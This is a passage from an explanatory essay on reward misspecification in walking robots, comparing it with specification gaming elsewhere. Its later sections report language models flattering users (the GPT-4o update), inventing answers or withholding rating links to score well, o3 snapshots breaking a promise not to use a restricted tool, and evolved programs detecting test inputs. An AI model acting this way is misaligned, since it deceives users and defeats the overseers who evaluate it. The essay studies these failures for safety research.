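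The team used Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, to train ten agents on each of 5,196 such rewards. They ranked the rewards by the agents' task scores, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked them again. The two rankings barely agreed. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, was 0.07 after lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.11 after changing the learning rate. In 1,000 further training runs, one reward led to an average total of about 12,600 points at a discount of 0.99 and 94,300 at 0.8.

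Switching algorithms had a similar effect. For 107 rewards written by people, the correlations between pairs of four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Chance differences between training runs also lower these correlations, so the figures may overstate the problem, but the large differences for individual rewards held up when the team repeated the runs. If robot rewards are similarly sensitive, a smoothness weight tuned for one team's algorithm may be too weak or too strong for a team that copies it but uses a different algorithm.

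### Thirty experts and one small task

Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people as they designed a reward for the same task. They were 17 PhD students, five research master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents.

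The participants knew the task score and could have used it as the reward, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward. Even so, 97% of the participants added hints, such as a reward for not being thirsty.

The team computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy did as well on the task as the best policy for the true score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had specified the wrong task for at least one layout.

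One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, although each number looks reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.3 per step. If it goes to the food instead, it earns 2.7 on the way there, even if it stays free of thirst the whole way, then about 10 while it eats and −9 on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty. The round trip earns about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

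Most participants (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Overlooking this accumulation can also make a noise penalty ineffective, because a robot can avoid the penalty by standing still, as aibo sometimes learned to do.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards, but their definition is broad. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had tried and rejected beat their final choice by 20,000 points with at least one of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 training episodes, that is a difference of four steps per episode out of 200. Some gaps were much larger. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

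### Faults in published driving rewards

Published rewards have faults too. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers on using reinforcement learning to drive simulated or real cars. They studied ten in detail, usually after writing to the researchers for missing information, and developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first five indicates a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

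| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe hints about how to drive? | 13 of 19 papers included hints; none of the eight studied in detail discussed their safety |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than the estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers, though one was for a racing game |
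| Does it have loopholes? | No catastrophic ones; one car kept to the centre of the track when another line was better |
| Does it omit something that matters? | All 10 did |
| Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count given |
| Did the designers use trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Is the description of the problem incomplete? | 9 of 10 papers |

Under one reward for driving round a roundabout, a car that crashed could outscore one that never moved. A car moving at 5 metres per second earned 5 points every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracted 10 points, which the car could earn back in a fifth of a second. The team estimated that a drive ending in a crash halfway scored about 601, while a car that never moved scored −50. The reward did include a collision penalty, but like many smoothness penalties, it was far too small.

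For the risk check, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car must succeed before the reward favours driving over staying parked. If G is the total reward for a drive, the required success rate p satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One reward function for driving across a junction gave 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. The estimated totals were 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time ran out. Crossing therefore scored better on average than waiting if it succeeded more than about 83% of the time, or about five times for every crash. Engineers could use the same calculation on a robot, for example to find how much extra tracking accuracy offsets a given amount of jitter in its reward.

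The check for omissions comes closest to the problem of shaking. Knox and colleagues listed eight things that matter in driving:

- progress
- time
- collisions
- obeying the law
- fuel
- wear
- passenger experience
- effects on the outside world

Every reward they studied in detail lacked at least one. They give the example of a car that makes good progress but with high acceleration and jerk, because its reward does not account for the passengers.

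None of the ten rewards penalised jerk or the change in steering from one step to the next. The nearest terms were a flat deduction of 0.1 whenever the car accelerated and a penalty on the squared steering angle. The steering penalty, like the squared-voltage penalty on Xu and Tran's cart, does not measure how often the wheels change direction.

### What this evidence implies about forgotten terms

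Neither study examined vibration or motor noise. Participants in the first study could not leave out a term, because they knew the true score and only had to fill in four numbers. Their mistakes show that trained people can get the weights wrong even when no term is missing, which suggests that balancing the twenty terms of a walking reward is harder.

The driving review is direct evidence that designers leave things out of reward functions, but it doesn't show that they forgot them. A research team may leave out passenger comfort on purpose to keep a problem simple. Knox and colleagues also call this check highly subjective, since they had to assume that their own list was complete. The check could not reveal the omission of anything missing from that list.

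They are wary of trial and error because it fits the problem to one algorithm, but they accept it for tuning a separate set of hints that help the agent learn, or when the agent's behaviour changes the designer's understanding of good performance. An engineer who hears a robot buzz and realises that quietness matters is in the second situation, so adding a noise term corrects the goal.

### Trial, complaint and revision by hand

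After a trial, an engineer can write the missing term into the reward, or a model can learn it from people's comparisons of behaviours or from the robot's sensor data. All three methods require a person or sensor to detect the fault first. Aibo's owners, for example, complained about its loud walking. Scripted tests like those in *AGILE* can catch rough joint motion before a robot moves, but only because someone decided to record jerk.

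Designers usually add reward terms by hand, which has side effects. In *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie*, Xie, Clary and colleagues (2019) found it hard to predict what a change to the reward would do when training a two-legged robot. Repeated additions made the reward increasingly cumbersome, and a policy trained further on the changed reward often lost good features of its old gait. In *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020) add that rewards built up by trial and error tend to work for only one gait.

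Xie and colleagues therefore let the designer write a completely new reward at each round while keeping the new policy close to the old one. They ran the old policy in simulation with random disturbances and recorded the action it intended in each state. The next policy then maximised

$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{new reward}} - w\,J_{\text{difference}}$$

where the second term is the average squared difference between the new policy's actions and the recorded ones. The new reward can then concentrate on what should change, such as smoother movement or higher steps, without restating everything the robot already does well. Between 5,000 and 10,000 recorded states were enough to reproduce a walking policy, and several generations of policies walked on the physical robot.

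The difference term preserves the old policy's bad behaviors as well as its good ones. If the old policy made a knee buzz and the new reward doesn't penalize the buzzing, it is likely to continue.

### Comparing behaviours

People can often tell which of two movements they prefer without being able to write a formula for it. Preference learning uses such choices to fit a reward. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each run a total score S and assumes that the probability of someone preferring run B to run A is

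$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{S_B}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}}$$

If B scores one point more than A, the model predicts that people will choose B 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices, and the fitted score becomes the reward.

In principle, this could add a reward term that nobody has named. If people consistently prefer the quieter of two robots, the model can learn to give higher scores to the joint motions that go with less noise. But people who compare silent videos from a simulator can't hear the robots, so their choices contain almost no information about noise.

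Two recent projects shaped the reward with feedback from AI models instead of people. In *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-5-mini compared records of simulated Unitree Go2 runs on velocity tracking, stability and smoothness. The team fitted a score for each criterion and took a weighted sum of the scores, choosing the weights by hand. On flat ground, the weights were 1.5 for tracking, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness.

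Asking about each criterion separately made the comparisons more reliable. GPT-5-mini's choices matched an expert's reward formula on 63% of pairs when it was asked one overall question. With separate questions, they matched the corresponding part of the formula on 88% of pairs for tracking, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. The smoothness figure is weaker evidence because the prompt included an instruction to prefer smaller differences between actions, which is nearly the formula itself. Naming the criteria in advance also gives up the main advantage of preference learning for this problem, which is that it might capture a fault nobody has named.

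Chen and colleagues reward the change in smoothness score from one moment to the next. Like Jeon and colleagues, they leave out the discount factor, so the changes do not cancel completely. They use no other reward that could outweigh the remainder, so the score still affects which policy is best.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) used visual feedback without fitting a preference model. One AI model wrote rewards, and another, Gemini 3.1 Pro, watched videos of the simulated results and described what was wrong. People took part only at the end, when they compared finished videos of three gaits. Depending on the gait, they preferred ROOT's version in 51 to 63% of the comparisons in which they had a preference.

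The team also ran a trotting policy seven or eight times on a physical Go2 and measured lower joint jerk than with Unitree's own controller. These runs tested the finished policy, and the search did not use the results. If the robot had shaken, someone would still have had to start another round.

### Learning a term from the robot's sensors

The current a walking robot draws from its battery is also hard to simulate, because it depends on the motors, their drive electronics and the other systems on board. In *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, Nai, You and colleagues (2025) measured this current on a Unitree Go1 and turned the measurements into a reward term.

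They started with a policy trained on an ordinary walking reward and recorded the battery current 50 times a second as the robot walked. They trained a neural network with a memory of recent inputs to predict the current from the torques and speeds of the twelve joints. A simulator also computes those torques and speeds, so the network could estimate the current of a simulated robot. They then fine-tuned the policy with a multiple of this estimate subtracted from the walking reward.

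The network is accurate only for motion like that in its training data. A policy that moves very differently could find a gait for which the prediction is low but the real current is high. Nai and colleagues therefore penalised the policy for straying too far from its starting point, then repeated the whole process with new data. In each round, they:

1. fitted the network to all the data so far
2. trained policies with different weights and limits on change
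3. tested the six with the lowest predicted current on the robot
4. used the best of the six as a starting point for the next round

Four rounds used 384,000 samples, or a little over two hours of data at 50 samples a second. The savings grew over the first three rounds and fell slightly in the fourth.

For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same starting policy with a conventional formula that adds mechanical power and heat in the motor windings:

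$$P = \sum_{\text{joints}} \max\big(0,\; \tau\,\dot{q} + c\,\tau^2\big)$$

Here τ is a joint's torque, q̇ is its speed, and c is a constant that depends on the motor. Net savings leave out the power the robot uses when its motors are idle, and gross savings include it.

| Speed (m/s) | Net saving, formula | Net saving, learned model | Gross saving, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 28.4% | 19.6% |
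| 0.8 | 6.2% | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| 1.1 | 5.0% | 24.2% | 19.4% |

The 24 to 28% reduction is therefore in the power used for walking. Total battery drain fell by about 20%, which would make a charge last roughly a quarter longer. The robot also finished walks of 400 metres indoors and 500 metres outdoors with more charge under the new policy than under the others.

The formula's power savings were small, and its predictions correlated negatively with the real savings across the policies tested on the robot. Many policies predicted to save power used more. A designer who relied on the formula in simulation would not have seen this. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a learned model, because the two methods were tested differently. Each had 24 policies tested on the robot, but the learned model improved between rounds of testing, while the formula stayed the same and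 its policies were tested in a single round.

The new policy also used smoother torques with smaller peaks at important joints, and it held the robot's front legs closer to the body. Nai and colleagues did not measure jitter or sound, so it is unknown whether the robot became quieter. They tested one robot on flat ground, but they expect the method to work for other quantities that are hard to simulate.

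Motor noise would be harder to model. The Go1 already reports its battery current, but measuring motor noise would require attaching a microphone and separating the sound of the motors from that of the footsteps and the fan. The learned model can also use only what the simulator computes. If a rattle comes from play in the gears and the simulated gears have none, joint torques and speeds may predict the rattle poorly. The force estimator in *QuietWalk* did not have this problem because the force under a foot follows closely from the motion of the joints.

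## Comparison with specification gaming in games, simulations and language models

A robot that walks at the commanded speed while its knees buzz satisfies its reward function but also does something its designers did not want. This is specification gaming if they intended to build a robot that people could live with, but not if they intended only to build one that walks.

### Side effect or reward hacking

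*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to write a wrong objective. An objective that covers the task but ignores everything else can lead to negative side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Reward hacking happens when an objective has an easy solution that scores well but defeats its purpose, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, distinguishes side effects, which are damage done while achieving the goal, from reward hacking, which raises the score without achieving it.

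By Lehman's test, shaking is usually a side effect rather than reward hacking, because the robot still does its task. The buzzing humanoid finished its dance, and the best Neuroflight drone followed the pilot's stick inputs. The quadruped that dived onto its head was hacking its reward, because it fell instead of walking.

A fault can be a side effect even if it raises the score. A robot may knock over a vase because doing so saves time, and Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent may badly disrupt its surroundings for even a tiny advantage on its task. Jitter that slightly improves tracking is a side effect of this kind.

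The behaviour could also be called gaming, because Krakovna and colleagues include the designers' unstated assumptions in the task specification, and anyone who builds a walking robot assumes that its motors will last. Xu and Tran's cart could not do its task once its wheel had broken. Lehman also points out that simulated robots often cannot damage themselves or anything else that matters. A policy that switches its motors violently in such a simulator exploits the fact that they do not wear out.

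Shaking is best classed as a side effect if the robot still does its task, and as reward hacking if the reward favours shaking that defeats the task. Shaking caused only by an inaccurate simulator is closest to a third category, which Amodei and colleagues call distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those in training.

| Fault | Does the robot do its task? | Does the fault raise the training reward? | Example |
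|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | No | Yes | The diving quadruped of Smith and colleagues |
| Side effect with an incentive | Yes | Yes | Some of the switching in Seyde and colleagues' simulated quadruped |
| Side effect without an incentive | Yes | Little or not at all | Loud footsteps in *Olaf* |
| Simulator gap | Sometimes | No, because it is absent in simulation | The oscillating arm of Bronars and colleagues |

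The repair depends on the classification. Designers can keep the task reward and add a penalty if the robot does its task, but the task term itself is usually wrong if the robot has hacked the reward.

### A formal definition of hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of two reward functions, such as the one a designer wrote and the one that captures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards put in opposite orders:

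$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Suppose J₁ counts only tracking, and J₂ also subtracts the squared change in action with a weight of 1. In the earlier invented example of weak penalties, the jittery policy scores 0.97 on J₁ and 0.81 on J₂, while the smooth policy scores 0.95 on both. The pair of rewards is hackable because J₁ ranks the jittery policy higher and J₂ ranks it lower.

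If jitter doesn't affect tracking, a jittery policy and a smooth one tie on J₁, so comparing them does not show hackability. But a third policy might be smooth and track slightly worse than the jittery one. The jittery policy would then score higher than the third on J₁ but lower on J₂, which makes the rewards hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. When the designer considers all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

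The proof is easiest to follow for policies that can flip a coin at the start of an episode. Suppose two rewards are not hackable and neither is constant. They then share a best policy and a worst policy. Under each reward, any other policy is worth the same as some mixture of those two, chosen between by a weighted coin. For example, if a policy matches a 60% chance of the best policy under J₁ but a 50% chance under J₂, then a mixture with a 55% chance is worse than that policy under J₁ and better under J₂, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are not hackable. The matching percentages must therefore always agree, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

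Omitting a term from a reward function can be safe when the choices are limited. In one published example, a person values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If a robot can only clean a room or leave it, rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom never reverses a true preference. Rewarding only the attic does, because the robot then prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen. Roughly, an omission is harmless if everything left out, taken together, matters less than the smallest thing included. A walking robot's reward cannot meet that condition, because two policies can differ in tracking by an arbitrarily small amount.

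Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes, Skalse and colleagues' result does not assume diminishing returns. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and its conclusion is weaker. They stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Nearly every robot reward is hackable, including those that produce quiet robots, so an engineer cannot use the definition to identify which rewards will cause trouble.

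*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more useful threshold. A policy counts as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than a reference policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. The written reward must also correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

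Whether a policy counts as specification gaming then depends on the reference it is compared with. In flight, the best Neuroflight policy was worse than the conventional controller on tracking error, roughness and current, so it falls below that reference however a designer weights the three. A noisy walking robot would not count as specification gaming if the reference were a robot that stands still.

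### A boat that never finished its race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case of specification gaming. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

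Anyone watching a replay could see that the boat was not racing, but a silent replay of the dancing humanoid would have missed its fault, which was in its sound. The boat's score was also a poor measure of its task, whereas a jittery robot's tracking score can be accurate.

A penalty for collisions would probably not have fixed the boat's behavior, because the boat could have kept circling without hitting anything, so the reward's task term needed to change. OpenAI proposed learning from human players, adding human feedback, or inferring the usual aim of a race from many similar games, but did not report testing any of these on the boat.

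### Creatures that moved by vibrating

In some simulations, shaking has been the winning strategy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual bodies by repeated selection. In one, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells.

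The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. Because the time steps were long, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a corrective force, which added energy that real ground would not supply. The creatures vibrated and drifted quickly across the surface.

Karl Sims had found a related fault in his virtual swimmers, which reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts. His simulator used Euler's method, which moves everything forward by one time step using the speeds and forces at the start of that step. A mass on a spring shows why this favours fast motion. If the mass oscillates at angular frequency ω and the time step is h, its energy E grows at every step:

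$$E_{t+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_t$$

With a step of 0.01 seconds, the false gain is about 0.4% per step at 1 Hz but 39% at 10 Hz.

Cheney's team stopped the soft robots from vibrating by changing the simulator to increase the damping at ground contact, raise the minimum body size and adjust the rule for time steps. A penalty on vibration might also have worked, but it would have left the source of free energy in place, and the robots could have exploited it with another kind of motion.

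The false energy would disappear on a physical machine, and the creature would stop moving. Neuroflight's drone, however, still flew accurately despite its jitter. If a shaking robot also loses most of its task performance on hardware, the simulator is the more likely cause, but if it performs as well as before and only runs hot or loud, the cause is more likely the reward.

### What changes as agents become more capable

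Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger agents exploit a flawed reward more. They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, called proxies, for these tasks and paired each with a true reward that the agent never received. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

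The proxies had three kinds of flaw, all of which also occur in robot rewards:

- Misweighting gives the right quantities the wrong importance, like a smoothness penalty that is too small.
- An ontological error uses the wrong quantity for a concept, like the squared voltage on Xu and Tran's cart. Pan and colleagues also put a missing political cost under this heading.
- A scope error measures the right thing over too small a range, as when 20-second training episodes end before a motor can overheat.

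For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents got larger. In four of those, it fell abruptly, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true aim was to keep the average journey short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged the car and slowed the others a little. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp, so it did not slow the traffic.

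This scored well because keeping one car stopped can raise the average speed. In a hypothetical case, if one car merges and all 20 cars travel at 18 metres per second, the average is 18. If that car stays on the ramp and the other 19 travel at 20, the average across all 20 is 19, even though the passenger in the stopped car never arrives.

Only one of the four misweighted proxies caused a fall in true reward, compared with four of the other five. One of the three that caused no fall was a traffic reward that penalised acceleration too little. This is mildly reassuring for designers whose smoothness term is too small rather than missing, although Pan and colleagues tested only nine proxies, which they chose themselves.

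The closest match to a shaking robot is a proxy reward that Pan and colleagues tested in the game Riverraid. The true reward favoured staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Pan and colleagues do not count this proxy among their five failures, but with longer training the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. Longer training often had a similar effect on the drone controllers of Mysore and colleagues.

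The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases where the true reward fell. A designer who checks that tracking and overall quality usually rise together has therefore not ruled out a policy that improves tracking but lowers overall quality.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They tested several detectors on five traffic and COVID problems. Each detector they report scored below 60% on at least one problem, where guessing would score 50%. Motor jitter is much easier to detect, because an engineer who suspects it can measure the high frequencies in the motor commands, whereas these detectors had to find faults that nobody had described in advance.

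### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

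Adding a term to a reward function can cause a fault as well as fix one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.4 higher on user ratings. Adding the ratings at equal weight makes the flattering answer score 0.1 higher overall, though the main signal hasn't changed. A smoothness penalty can become too weak in the same way when designers add new task terms.

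Before OpenAI released the model, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model.

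The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the behaviour was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good.

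The dancing humanoid and the high-scoring motion that BIRD's raters rejected are close parallels to a robot that shakes because its reward function misses shaking. GPT-4o's flattery is different because flattery can please the person it harms, which made user ratings part of the problem. Owners' complaints about a loud robot are usually good evidence that something is wrong, since the people around it have no reason to like the buzz.

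### Specification gaming in reasoning models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested language models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, a model had to complete several written tasks, but one task file was empty. The model had information that the scoring program checked only whether every answer was present and correctly formatted. Inventing an answer counted as gaming, while reporting the empty file did not. In another setting, a customer-service model could withhold the link to a rating form from angry customers.

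One study found that all the frontier models it tested gamed the specification in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The study defines specification gaming as any unintended action that scores highly, even if the model also does its task. Jitter that improves a robot's tracking score would also meet that definition.

The team compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms, so a rate of 10% would become 13.2% to 27%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

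Some of the rise may reflect greater ability more than a stronger tendency to game, because the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to game them. The team also had no access to the training environments of the leading companies' models, so it could not tell whether those models had learned particular tricks there. Higher reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All the models gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error ranges overlapped in three of six cases.

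Telling a model not to use a specific exploit is roughly equivalent to adding a missing reward term. It lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, but did not eliminate gaming. In the empty-file setting, telling models to skip impossible tasks cut the rate to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%, but this worked less well in the coding settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to help less in real use, where nobody knows every exploit beforehand. Robot designers have the same difficulty with noises they did not anticipate.

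### Models that reason about their grader

A language model can also learn what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured this by changing those beliefs.

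One study trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task.

The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

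Nobody could run this experiment on an ordinary walking policy, because the policy's inputs describe the robot's motion and commands, not a grader. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a coding model that always skips difficult tests out of learned habit, and motor jitter resembles that habit.

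The difference affects how well a penalty works. A strong enough smoothness penalty changes the jittery behaviour itself. Penalising a reward-seeking model may only teach it which behaviour its grader currently checks, so it behaves well when observed and differently elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues say their results make this risk more plausible but do not demonstrate it.

A system can still defeat a test without any concept of a grader. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria evolved simple self-copying programs. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. They survived the test and copied themselves quickly outside it.

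A motor policy could develop a similar response only if engineers repeatedly selected policies using a test whose sensor readings or commands differed from those in normal use. Scripted tests like those in *AGILE* don't create this risk when engineers use them only to inspect finished policies. If the scores also guide a long automated search, varying the script would be sensible.

### The cases compared

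| Case | Does the fault raise the score? | Is it visible in training? | Who notices? | How quickly? | Does adding a term fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking or noisy robot | Sometimes | Jitter often is; sound and heat usually are not | People near the robot, or engineers with motor data | Seconds for a buzz, minutes for heat | Often, if the reward is the cause and the weight is large enough |
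| Boat race | Yes | Yes, in a replay | Researchers | Not reported | Untested; the task term was wrong |
| Vibrating soft robots | Yes | Yes, in the animation | Researchers | Not reported | The team fixed the simulator instead |
| Car stopped on the ramp | Yes | Yes, if someone checks journey times | Researchers who know the true reward | Only once networks are large enough | Untested; the proxy measured the wrong quantity |
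| GPT-4o update | Probably | The release metrics missed it | Some testers in part, then OpenAI after release | Two days after the full rollout | Untested; OpenAI restored the old model |
| Gaming by reasoning models | Yes | Unknown for closed models | Researchers with special tests | Not reported | Instructions reduce it but do not end it |
| Reward-seeking in o3 snapshots | Yes, if the model is right about its grader | Only with special tests | Researchers | It grew during training | Perhaps not |

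The shaking robot's fault is unusually easy to notice once the machine runs. Noticing the fault in the GPT-4o case took days and a very large number of users, and finding reward-seeking required training extra copies of a model. For robots, the serious delay comes earlier, between writing the reward and first running the policy on hardware.

### How far the comparison reaches

A control engineer could object that this has little to do with advanced AI, and that comparing a buzzing knee with a model that breaks promises makes an ordinary fault sound sinister. Chattering is an old problem with known treatments, and a robot can shake even when its reward is sound. The policy doesn't plan or know about its designers, and the motors limit how much harm it can do.

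Much of the objection is right. It is strongest when the shaking comes from differences between the simulator and the hardware, because such shaking is not evidence about wrongly specified goals. The comparison also gives no reason to expect a motor policy to deceive, or to think that a fix for jitter would work on a reward-seeking language model.

The objection is weaker against the claim that these systems share a cause. Amodei and colleagues argued that good objectives are hard to write for general reasons, such as goals that a system can observe only in part, and not merely because individual designers are incompetent. Krakovna and colleagues add that false assumptions, often about details the designer never thought of, can affect real deployments as well as simulations. Designers could not see a fault that mattered to them when their simulator had no sound, or when their release tests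 did not measure sycophancy.

Robots also make this kind of omission unusually easy to study. Researchers can measure the missing quantity afterwards in amps, decibels or degrees. They can raise a penalty in small steps, find the weight at which behaviour changes and check the result on a physical robot. Flattery in a language model is harder to study, because people may disagree about whether an answer is flattering and the model may detect that it is being tested.

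Engineers can discover a buzz by running the robot, and the fault is usually easy to correct. Amodei and colleagues accept that trial and error can handle such problems in fairly simple systems, but expect it to work less well for agents that act over longer periods under more complicated rewards. The robot cases are good evidence that designers omit things from reward functions, but because the resulting faults are obvious, we can learn little from them about faults that stay hidden.

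Robots could provide better evidence about the abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues found. Researchers could train policies of many sizes on one fixed walking reward, then measure jitter, current and sound on the same machine. The parallel with other forms of specification gaming would be much stronger if roughness rose suddenly at some size while tracking kept improving. A slow rise, or none, would support the control engineer's view.
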